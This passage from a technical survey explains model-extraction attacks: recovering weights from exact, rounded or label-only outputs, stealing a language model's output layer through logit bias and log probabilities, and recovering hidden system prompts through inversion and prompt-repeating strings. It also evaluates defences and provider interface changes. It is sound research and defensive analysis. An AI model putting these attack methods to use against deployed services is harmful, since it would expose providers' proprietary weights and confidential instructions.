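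Liu and colleagues traced this failure to two causes. In deeper layers, the attacker often had too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and the original method did not detect that the values it returned were wrong. It could also treat kinks from later layers as kinks in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems and improving the recovery of signs, they performed the first complete extraction whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Their targets included networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copies' outputs were within 0.036% of the originals' on 73% of the input space.

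This is progress in depth, but the networks were very narrow. The one trained on CIFAR-10 had 3,072 inputs and about 25,000 parameters, 98% of them in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Comparing this network with the one with 1.2 million parameters gives a better picture of the state of the field than either result alone.

The attacks described so far use a single output number, but most classifiers return one for each class. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) improves on these attacks by using all the outputs. Suppose the two-neuron network had a second output that gave the first neuron a weight of −2 instead of 3. At the same kink, the slopes of this output would change by (−4, 2), in the same ratio as (6, −3). The same queries therefore measure the neuron's weights twice, and the attacker can combine the measurements to reduce the effect of rounding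 errors. With ten outputs, there are up to ten measurements.

The matrix of slope changes has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same list of weights. Abad and colleagues find the list that best fits all the rows. This gave better estimates than using one output, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic. A provider who returned only one raw score would remove this advantage, but the original attack needs only one.

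In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a study of extraction through power consumption, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) explain why they could not simply use these query attacks on their targets. The polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work on relatively small or simple ReLU networks, while their targets were larger image classifiers running in 16-bit arithmetic. In that format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. If the network reads its inputs in the same format, an input of 1 + 10^−6 is rounded to 1 before the network computes anything.

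The attacker also has to know the network's layout and be free to submit any numbers as input, including values that no real image or application would contain. Attacks on networks with smooth activation functions, which have no kinks to find, need different methods, as do attacks on the output layer of a large language model. None of these obstacles applies to logistic regression, so anyone who returns precise probabilities from such a model should assume that a customer can copy it.

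### A defence that changes the weights

Most defences against extraction change what the provider returns. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) proposes changing the weights instead and leaving the outputs exact. During training, the method, which later papers call TraintoDefend, penalises differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. The provider can apply the penalty to the first layer alone, since attackers must recover that layer before they can reach the others. The penalty adds no work when the model answers queries, and in tests it changed accuracy by less than 1%.

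Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch between active and inactive together, so an attacker measuring at a kink would see the combined effect of several neurons and be unable to separate them. In their experiments, existing attacks succeeded against unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours. *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), a press release from their university, NC State, reports that attacks that ran for days failed against the retrained networks. In the same release, Aysu predicted that attackers "will eventually find a way around" such measures.

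Kurian and Aysu's argument for the defence had a gap from the start. When two neurons have identical weights, the combined measurement still gives the attacker the right ratio of weights, but they use this case as their example and conclude that the ratio is wrong. Suppose the two-neuron network above had an extra copy of its first neuron, with an output weight of 1. The slopes at the kink would change by 3 × (2, −1) + 1 × (2, −1) = (8, −4), and the ratio would still be 2 to −1. The attacker would recover the pair as a single neuron, which doesn't harm the attack because merging identical neurons doesn't change what the network computes.

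Neurons that are similar but not identical switch at slightly different inputs, so a small enough step can separate them. Kurian and Aysu estimated an attacker's chance of success from how often a random input leaves one neuron active and the other inactive. This is rare for similar neurons, but the attacker doesn't rely on random inputs and instead searches for kinks to find where a neuron switches.

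In November 2026, less than a year after Kurian and Aysu presented the defence at NeurIPS, Wu, Liu and colleagues broke it in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They took six protected networks that Kurian and Aysu had released and checked whether similar neurons switched together. For each network, they examined between 116,254 and 301,632 small steps around kinks. When the steps were about 0.00003 or shorter, no step made two first-layer neurons switch. At 0.0001, this happened in 15 cases in one network and never in the other five.

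The measurements were therefore sound, and the old attack had failed later, when sorting them by neuron. Its rule for assigning two kinks to the same neuron was too lax. With 784 inputs, it treated two measurements as a match if about ten of their weight ratios agreed, however much the rest differed. That had worked for ordinary networks, but measurements from different neurons easily passed the test if the neurons were similar. The program also merged any two groups that had a single match between them. In all four of the protected networks for which Wu and colleagues report the grouping, it mixed up every first-layer neuron with others.

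The replacement, SimBreak, compares all the weights that two measurements share. It finds the factor that best scales the first set to the second, and accepts a match only if the weights as a whole and the bias agree under that factor. The bias matters because two neurons can have nearly proportional weights but switch at different places. With this change, recovery of the first layer's weights rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

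The protected networks had two, three or eight hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons. Wu and colleagues recovered only the first layer's weights, and those only up to scale and sign. An attacker would still face the usual difficulties in extracting the deeper layers, but Kurian and Aysu's penalty on the first layer would no longer stop them there.

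## Rounded outputs and label-only answers

Returning fewer decimals, an obvious defence against attacks on exact outputs, does little to protect the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. If the provider rounds to two decimals, the three queries return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 instead of 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.3775. The same equations then give a bias of 0.49 and weights of (1.95, −0.98), all within 3% of the true values.

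Spacing the queries further apart reduces the error, because the logit changes more while the rounding error stays about the same. Measuring each weight using queries at −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 gives (1.98, −1.00). This works only up to a point, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. At (4, 0) the true probability is 0.9998, which rounds to 1.00, a value with no finite logit.

The attacker can get round that limit by finding the inputs where the rounded answer changes. The answer switches from 0.62 to 0.63 at an unrounded probability of 0.625, where the logit is ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.5108. With x₂ held at 0, a binary search finds this switch at x₁ = 0.0054. It finds the switch from 0.37 to 0.38, where the logit is −0.5108, at x₁ = −0.5054. The logit changes by 1.0217 over a distance of 0.5108, so the weight is 2. A longer search gives more decimals, so rounding does not make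 the attack less accurate. At about 20 queries per switch, the loan classifier with 1,001 parameters would take about 20,000 queries instead of 1,001.

### Rounding a ReLU network's output

The original attack on ReLU networks is more fragile, because it measures slopes over steps of about a millionth. To test how well rounding stops it, Noman and colleagues rounded the output to the nearest multiple of s = 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. This makes s about 5 × 10^−10 with 32 bits and about 0.008 with 8 bits. They ran the original program on three small networks, each trained from three random starting points. It succeeded in eight of nine runs with 64 bits and in none with 32.

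Rounding the outputs to 32 bits changed them by about one part in ten billion on average, which customers would hardly notice. This is far above the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, although the researchers describe it as below that noise. Rounding the stored weights instead gave much less protection, and the attack still worked almost perfectly at 16 bits. A network with slightly different weights still has slopes and kinks to measure, whereas a rounded output is flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps.

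Noman and colleagues then designed an attack for the staircase, which takes slopes over intervals as wide as possible. If f_r is the rounded output and R is half the width of the interval, the estimate is:

slope ≈ (f_r(x + R) − f_r(x − R)) / 2R

If outputs are rounded to the nearest multiple of s, each is off by at most s/2, so a slope estimated from two queries, one at distance R on each side of a point, is off by at most s/(2R). Suppose the provider rounds the output of the two-neuron network, 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4), to two decimals. At (1, 0) the true slope along x₁ is 5. Two queries a millionth apart usually return the same number, which gives an estimated slope of 0. Occasionally their outputs round to different values, which gives an estimate of 10,000. With R = 1, the attacker queries (0, 0) and (2, 0) and gets −2.5 and 7.5, which gives a slope of 5, with a rounding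 error of at most 0.005.

A wide interval is useful only if it contains no kink, so the program checks whether the output at the midpoint lies about halfway between the outputs at the ends. It starts with a small R and quadruples it until the outputs at the ends differ by at least 64 rounding steps, which keeps the error in the slope below 2%. If the midpoint check fails, it halves R.

The new attack doesn't need to measure right beside a kink either, because it measures slopes at many points along a line and subtracts each from the next. Where a single neuron has switched between two points, the difference is again a multiple of that neuron's weights. The program collects about 200 differences, groups those that point in the same direction and takes the median of each group. It then tries combinations of signs and fits the output layer.

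| Bits | Rounding step | Successful runs, 20 inputs and 10 neurons | Successful runs, 40 inputs and 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10^−10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 0.000008 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 14 | 0.0001 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Noman and colleagues set a low bar for success, counting a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits were off by about 0.01%, but on a network with 80 inputs and 40 neurons the error was 12% at 32 bits and 35% at 18 bits. At 32 bits, the attack on that network took 7.7 million queries, or about 2,300 for each of its roughly 3,300 parameters. The original attack needed about 30 queries per parameter on a much larger network and made a nearly exact copy. Even where the adapted attack works, rounding greatly increases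 the number of queries it needs and often leaves the attacker with a rough copy.

A provider could also round more. Rounding to 16 bits changes the output by about five parts per million on average, which is still negligible for most users. Noman and colleagues consider 8 bits safe, though rounding that far changes the output by about one part in a thousand.

But their evidence for a safe level is weak. They say the attack fails at 16 bits because an interval long enough to span many rounding steps is too long to avoid kinks. At 16 bits, though, 64 rounding steps change the output by only 0.002, roughly a thousandth of these networks' typical output. A straight line through the ten-neuron network crosses at most ten kinks, so most intervals that short should contain none. Some other part of the program may be causing the failure. In a preliminary run on a network with two hidden layers of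 15 neurons, the same approach produced copies with errors of 11% to 12% at 32, 16 and even 8 bits, and failed only at 4 bits. An attacker could also search for the exact inputs where the rounded output changes, as with logistic regression. Two such points between neighbouring kinks would be enough to measure a slope.

All these networks were tiny and trained on random data. Larger networks usually have more kinks along any line, so the kinks are closer together, which might make rounding more effective.

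### Rounding and smooth activation functions

Many current networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which have no kinks. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attack such networks through curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. They targeted feed-forward blocks, which are pairs of layers found throughout transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The blocks came from small image classifiers and had 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons.

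For a single neuron, the curvature involving inputs i and j is proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on i and j. Each neuron therefore adds its own pattern to the block's curvature. Every output of the block mixes the same 128 patterns in different proportions, so the attacker can look for one set of patterns that accounts for all the mixtures. This reveals the ratios between each neuron's weights, but not their overall size or sign. All the measurements come from one batch of 8,193 queries around a single point.

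To measure curvature along one input, the attacker compares three outputs:

curvature ≈ (f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h²

Estimating curvature requires dividing by h², which makes the estimate more sensitive to rounding than a slope estimate is. If the provider rounds to four decimals, the rounding error can reach 2 at h = 0.01 but only about 0.002 at h = 0.3. A wider step increases a second error, which arises because the curvature changes over the interval and which grows with h². The attacker needs a step that keeps both errors small.

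Hasan and Vassilev tested rounding outputs to four decimals and, separately, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The scores below measure how closely the recovered directions match the true ones on average, with 1 for a perfect match. With exact outputs, the attack scored 0.92 on the same block at h = 0.01.

| Step h | Score with rounding | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
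| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A score of 0.33 is not much better than random directions would get after the best matching, so a test at h = 0.01 alone would have made both defences look complete. Using a larger step removed almost all of the protection. The attacker can choose the step size without knowing the true weights by trying several and keeping the one whose measurements best fit a set of shared patterns. Each extra step size tried requires another 8,193 queries.

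The table covers one GELU network and one random seed. The attacker also had unusual access, sending arbitrary numbers straight into an inner block and reading its raw output. A company might expose a block like this if it splits a model between several machines, but an ordinary customer sends an image or text to the whole model. Many language models use gated feed-forward blocks, which this method doesn't cover.

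### What labels reveal about a linear classifier

Suppose the provider of the logistic regression stops returning probabilities and answers only "yes" or "no". The attacker can still search for the decision boundary, where the logit is zero. A halving search along the x₁ axis finds the boundary point (−0.25, 0), and one along the x₂ axis finds (0, 0.5). These give two equations:

−0.25w₁ + b = 0 and 0.5w₂ + b = 0

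So w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b, and the "yes" at (0, 0) shows that b is positive. The attacker can learn nothing more from the labels, because weights of (20, −10) with a bias of 5 would produce the same label for every input as weights of (2, −1) with a bias of 0.5, although the probability at (0, 0) would be 99% instead of 62%.

The copy therefore makes all the same decisions as the original. It also ranks cases in the same order, from the clearest "no" to the clearest "yes", but the attacker can't attach probabilities to them. An attacker with records of real outcomes, such as which loans borrowers repaid, could choose the one missing number to fit those records.

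For the loan classifier, the attacker needs 1,000 boundary points at about 20 queries each, or about 20,000 queries in total. This is the same number as for probabilities rounded to two decimals, and it is close to the minimum set by the counting bound for 1,000 ratios of 20 bits each. For this kind of model, returning labels instead of rounded probabilities therefore hides little besides the scale.

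### Bends in the decision boundary

Labels hide much more of a neural network, because most of its kinks, the points where a neuron switches on or off, don't affect the label. If an image is clearly a dog, the answer will still be "dog" after a neuron switches. The attacker notices a switch only if it happens on the decision boundary, which can bend only where a neuron switches.

Suppose the provider of the two-neuron network returns "high" when the output is above −1.5, "low" when it is below −3, and "medium" in between. The boundary between "high" and "medium" consists of two straight pieces that meet at (−1, −1.5). The boundary between "medium" and "low" bends at (−0.5, −0.5). The first neuron causes both bends, so its total is zero everywhere on the line through these two points. That line is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, which gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor.

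*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an attack on larger networks. To find a bend, the attacker uses binary search to locate two nearby points on the boundary, then follows the straight line through them. The boundary bends where the line leaves it. The attacker then measures the boundary's orientation on each side of the bend, using one binary search per input direction.

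A bend is a single point when the model has two inputs, but with 3,072 inputs it is a ridge that extends in 3,070 directions. The surface on which the neuron switches extends in 3,071, so one ridge determines that surface except for a rotation around the ridge, and a second ridge from the same neuron fixes the rotation. Ridges from different neurons almost never lie on one flat surface, so the attacker can also group ridges by neuron by checking whether they do. The attack then proceeds layer by layer, as it does with exact outputs.

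The attacker still has to determine which side of its surface each neuron is active on. The attack on exact outputs compared how fast the output changed on the two sides, which labels don't show. Carlini and colleagues instead measure how far the boundary runs on each side before it bends again. An active neuron passes its changes on to later layers, so neurons there tend to switch sooner and the straight piece of boundary tends to be shorter on the active side. A single comparison can mislead, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends. In the experiment, this took at least 100 bends per neuron in two of the layers and at least 1,000 in the other two.

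Researchers had worked on extracting models from labels since the early 1990s. Carlini and colleagues describe the best earlier attack, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, as limited to two-class classifiers. Its running time grew exponentially because it had to guess each neuron's sign, and its largest targets had four hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights of each layer, usually to at least 18 bits, and the correct sign of every neuron.

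The researchers tested the parts of the attack separately. When they attacked a layer, they assumed perfect knowledge of the layers before it. They calculated the boundary's orientation from the network's own parameters instead of measuring it through queries. They also skipped sorting about a million bends, which would have taken weeks, and only checked afterwards that the sorting test worked. The experiment shows that labels contain enough information to recover this network, but nobody extracted the network from labels alone.

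The shortcut on orientation leaves most of the queries out of the count. Measuring orientation on both sides of one bend takes about 6,100 halving searches of 40 queries each, or about 250,000 queries. The deeper layers can need millions of bends. A million bends would take about 250 billion queries, or eight years at a thousand queries a second.

### Neurons that never switch

The attack works only if every neuron bends the boundary somewhere. In the example with three labels, the second neuron is active all along both boundaries, so it never bends them and the attacker can't find the line on which it switches.

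*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that neurons that rarely switch state become a serious obstacle to extraction in deep networks. The researchers trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing, fed them random inputs, and looked for the neurons in each layer that switched least often. The chance of seeing these neurons switch fell exponentially with depth. In another test, the number of bends the attack found for a neuron was proportional to how often the neuron switched.

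The copy can safely leave out a neuron that is always inactive, but one that is always active affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues left one always-active neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The recovered weights were slightly wrong, and collecting more bends eventually stopped helping. These errors can make the attack fail in later layers.

Their remedy is to copy the neuron without its ReLU. A neuron that is always active only multiplies and adds, so its contribution merges with the next layer's, and the attacker can recover the two together from bends the next layer causes. In the three-label example, replacing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4) with x₁ + x₂ + 4 changes the output only where it is above −1.5 either way, so every label stays the same. Ito and colleagues tested the method on layers with 1, 2 and 13 always-active neurons and recovered their combined contribution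 almost exactly.

Recovering every parameter of a deep network from labels may therefore take exponentially many queries, or be impossible if a neuron never switches. The evidence for exponential growth comes from random inputs, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient search. A copy that differs from the original only on extremely rare inputs is easier to make and probably good enough for most attackers.

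Ito and colleagues call their own attack and the 2024 one "entirely theoretical" because both assume the attacker can locate bends without numerical error. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* has since addressed complete extraction from labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports label-only experiments on a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images.

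Wu and colleagues conclude from the attacks on rounded outputs and labels that reducing output precision does not generally prevent extraction. Their warning is right, but the attacks don't show that a large commercial network can be extracted. To recover 18 bits per parameter from the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 935,370 parameters, an attacker who sees only one of ten labels per query needs at least 5 million queries by the counting bound. The 2024 method would need about 250 billion. A better attack could need any number of queries between those two figures, and a provider who returns only labels can rely on the lower one.

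## What a language model's token probabilities reveal

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of d numbers. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with d columns and one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives one logit per token. It then converts the logits into probabilities as a classifier does. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. Meta's first Llama models had 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

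The attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to a language model. A customer can submit only whole tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a millionth, and the layers contain much more than ReLU neurons. But the model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication, so an attacker can start with that step.

### Four tokens and two hidden numbers

Take a model with four tokens and d = 2. The table shows its matrix and the logits it gives after three prompts.

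| Token | Row of the matrix | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| water | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| juice | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the logits. Four logits could vary in four independent ways, but in this example the third output is the second minus the first, and every later output will also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, therefore stays at 2, and the attacker can infer that d is 2.

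The outputs also determine the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. Suppose the attacker uses the first two outputs as the columns of a new matrix. The row for "tea" is then (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and the row for "milk" is (2, 1) instead of (0, 1). With hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), this matrix gives the same three outputs. It equals the true matrix multiplied by a 2×2 matrix, but the attacker can't work out which one from the logits alone.

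Knowing two outputs also saves queries later. If a new prompt gives "tea" a logit of 4 and "milk" a logit of 0, the attacker can calculate that "water" has 4 and "juice" has 8.

As with the loan classifier, returning probabilities instead of logits changes little. The attacker takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts one token's value from all the others, which gives the differences between the logits. These differences still depend linearly on the hidden vector, so their rank is still at most d.

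In a real model, rounding prevents the outputs from being exact combinations of one another, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much a set of outputs varies in each independent direction. The number of directions before the variation drops to almost nothing is the estimate of d. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

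### Extracting the last layer of commercial models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial provider that returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token, for example to ban a word. An attacker could combine the two features to recover the full list. Adding a large bias to an unlikely token pushes it into the top five, and the attacker then reads its log probability and subtracts the bias. Because the bias also lowers every other token's probability, the attacker compares the result with a token whose bias hasn't changed. Each query gives the logits of four new tokens.

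With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models.

| Model | d | Queries to find d | Cost to find d | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
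| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of the hidden dimension d were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finding d takes fewer queries than extracting the output matrix because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens. Carlini and colleagues extracted the matrices of ada, with under 20 million queries, and babbage, with under 40 million, then deleted both matrices. After the best change of coordinates, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

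Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated d to be 4,096, arguing that faulty outputs would inflate the count and that model designers traditionally choose powers of two. The second argument is weak, since babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions and two of the first Llama models have 5,120 and 6,656. Their inference that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token also depends on the estimate of 4,096.

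OpenAI's servers sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same query, which acted as an accidental defence. Finlayson and colleagues told the versions apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens. They estimated that four such versions would raise the number of queries needed for one full output from 25,000 to 133,000, which would slow the attack but not stop it.

Neither group recovered parameters from any layer but the last, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do so. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, that layer's matrix has 131 million entries, or about 2% of the total. The attacker still lacks the change of coordinates, which is 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about an eighth of the information needed to know the matrix exactly. Carlini and colleagues show that the attacker could in principle halve this gap, but they have no efficient method. A competitor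 who wants the model's abilities would gain far more by training a surrogate on text the model writes. The attack matters because it recovered exact parameters from a commercial language model, for a few dollars, through two features that looked harmless.

### What the interface changes could stop

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. Their paper doesn't list each company's changes, but it analyses the main options. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appeared to be relying on the attack being inefficient without log probabilities.

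A provider can forbid customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, which Carlini and colleagues estimate makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. After prompt 1 in the toy model, the logit for "water" is 3 higher than the logit for "juice", so the model outputs "juice" once its bias exceeds 3. The attacker can find this threshold with the halving search from the loan example, using the output token as the label. By adjusting many tokens at once, the researchers recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit. When they could see the top five log probabilities, they recovered 23 bits with a quarter of a query per logit.

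Finlayson and colleagues point out that the high cost of such a search stops protecting a provider once one attacker has paid it. That attacker can publish the d full outputs they collected, and anyone else can then measure d logits of a new output and calculate the rest. This cuts the work by a factor of about 24 for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and d = 4,096.

Weakening both features doesn't stop the attack either. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returns only the top token's log probability and lets customers either lower a token's logit by 1 or leave it unchanged. Lowering an unlikely token's logit makes the top token very slightly more probable, by an amount that depends on the unlikely token's probability. One query was enough to recover each logit, though with only about six bits of precision.

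According to both papers, the attack should fail if the provider removes logit bias. Customers could then no longer use it to keep a model's output to a required format or to steer its style. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers ban a list of tokens as a compromise, and write that this would still prevent their attack. That would depend on the length of the list. If customers could ban any number of tokens and also see log probabilities, an attacker could ban the most likely tokens, read the log probabilities of the next few, and repeat this through the vocabulary. Limiting the list to well below d tokens would prevent this.

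A provider can also change the model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to an attacker to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 by adding small random components to its last layer. Finlayson and colleagues note that some designs don't pass their outputs through a small hidden vector. Such a design would prevent the attack completely, but the provider would have to train a new model.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

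Many companies build products by placing hidden instructions before the customer's input. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including those instructions. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Far into the passage, the swap barely changed the probabilities of likely tokens, but it still detectably changed those of unlikely ones.

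A prompt of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most 958 bits, while a hidden vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536. The vector's capacity therefore doesn't rule out recovering the whole prompt from the probabilities of a single token.

Morris and colleagues collected 2.33 million prompts, recorded the probabilities that Llama 2 gave for the token after each one, and trained a smaller language model to reconstruct the prompts from those probabilities. The smaller model recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word from the base version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version. Many of its mistakes kept the prompt's structure but got the names wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about *Of Mice and Men* as one about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

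Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) improved the attack in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by using the low rank of the outputs. Slightly more than d log probabilities contain all the information in the full list, so an attacker on gpt-3.5-turbo would need about 4,600 per token instead of 100,277. They used this reduction to track the probabilities over many successive tokens of the answer, because some parts of a prompt affect only later tokens. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each attack recovered exactly. The inverters were trained on prompts like those in the first results column.

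| What the attacker sees | Prompts similar to the training data | Requests for code | Conversations with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Probabilities for 1 token, 2023 attack | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Probabilities for 1 token, 2025 attack | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Probabilities for 16 tokens, 2025 attack | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens, 2025 attack | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

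The instructions that companies want to hide are harder to recover than ordinary requests. On two collections of such instructions, the inverter's guesses scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for overlap with the true words, compared with 89 for prompts like its training data. After further training on 50 examples from each collection, the scores rose to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues think the difference arises because developers train chat models not to reveal their instructions.

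The inverter also has to be trained on outputs from the model it attacks. When the researchers used one trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 against the 13-billion-parameter version, the overlap score was 47. Against Mistral 7B, another company's model, it was 38, well below the 61 of an attack that used only text. Training an inverter on a closed model would be very expensive. To collect 4,600 log probabilities for each of 2 million prompts, at four per query, the attacker would need more than 2 billion queries, even if each query covered every token of the answer. The attack is much more practical against a product built on an open model, because the attacker can run a private copy to produce the training data.

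### Showing fewer probabilities

Morris and colleagues also tested how much of the list their inverter needed. Recovery was poor until they gave it almost all the probabilities. Showing only the top five or 20 may still be unsafe, because they had trained the inverter on complete lists and replaced the missing entries in the test with an average value. An adaptive attacker would train a new inverter on short lists.

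*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on a model's logits to predict facts about its input that the question hadn't asked about, a less ambitious goal than recovering the prompt's wording. The classifiers were less accurate with only the top 20 logits than with more of the list, but they still predicted many of these facts better than chance, in some cases after training on as few as 100 examples. A short list may therefore hide a prompt's wording but still reveal something about its content.

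Removing the probabilities doesn't hide everything either, although Morris and colleagues call returning only text, and always choosing the most likely token, the "only foolproof way" to protect a prompt. In their own tests, the best of 20 strings designed to make a model repeat its prompt recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly from the basic version of Llama 2, using only the text of its replies. None of these strings recovered a prompt exactly from the chat version, but the text-only attack in the table recovered about a fifth of the prompts most like its training data.

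### Who returns token probabilities in 2026

Google and OpenAI have withdrawn log probabilities from recent models. Google had allowed customers only a few requests for them per day with Gemini 1.5, according to a developer in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*. In July 2025, more than a year after the extraction papers, Google announced them as a feature for business customers, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, recommended using them to flag uncertain classifications for a human, suggest the next word as a user types, and check whether retrieved documents support an answer.

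Google then stopped returning log probabilities from its next generation of models. A developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault, and was told on Google's forum that log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. LossFunctionary found in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions interface also leaves them out.

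OpenAI's general reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists up to 20 log probabilities per token and a logit bias between −100 and 100, but warns that support varies by model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got log probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although some requests for two or more alternatives failed. The first developer had reasoning switched off, which is the default according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave log probabilities out of requests to the current flagship models, which don't support them.

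Neither company gives security as the reason in these documents, and Google introduced the feature after it knew about the attack. Attackers can no longer read scores directly from these models, but neither can honest customers or outside auditors.

Carlini and colleagues had warned that other settings might leak logits too, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and top-k, which limits the choice to the k most likely. GPT-6.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting. The latest general-purpose Gemini models accept neither setting, according to Google's guide to configuring their responses, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*.

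OpenAI's list of settings to remove when moving to GPT-6.2 does not include logit bias. If the new models accept it, the slower search that works without log probabilities might still be possible. It would be harder than in 2024, because an attacker who can't set the temperature to zero has to repeat queries to find out which token is most likely.

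## Random noise and misleading probabilities

Instead of shortening an answer, a provider can make it slightly wrong. The simplest method is to add a new random number to each score. Suppose the provider of the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every probability. For the input (0, 0), the model computes 0.6225, but an attacker who sends that input twice might receive 0.66 and then 0.59.

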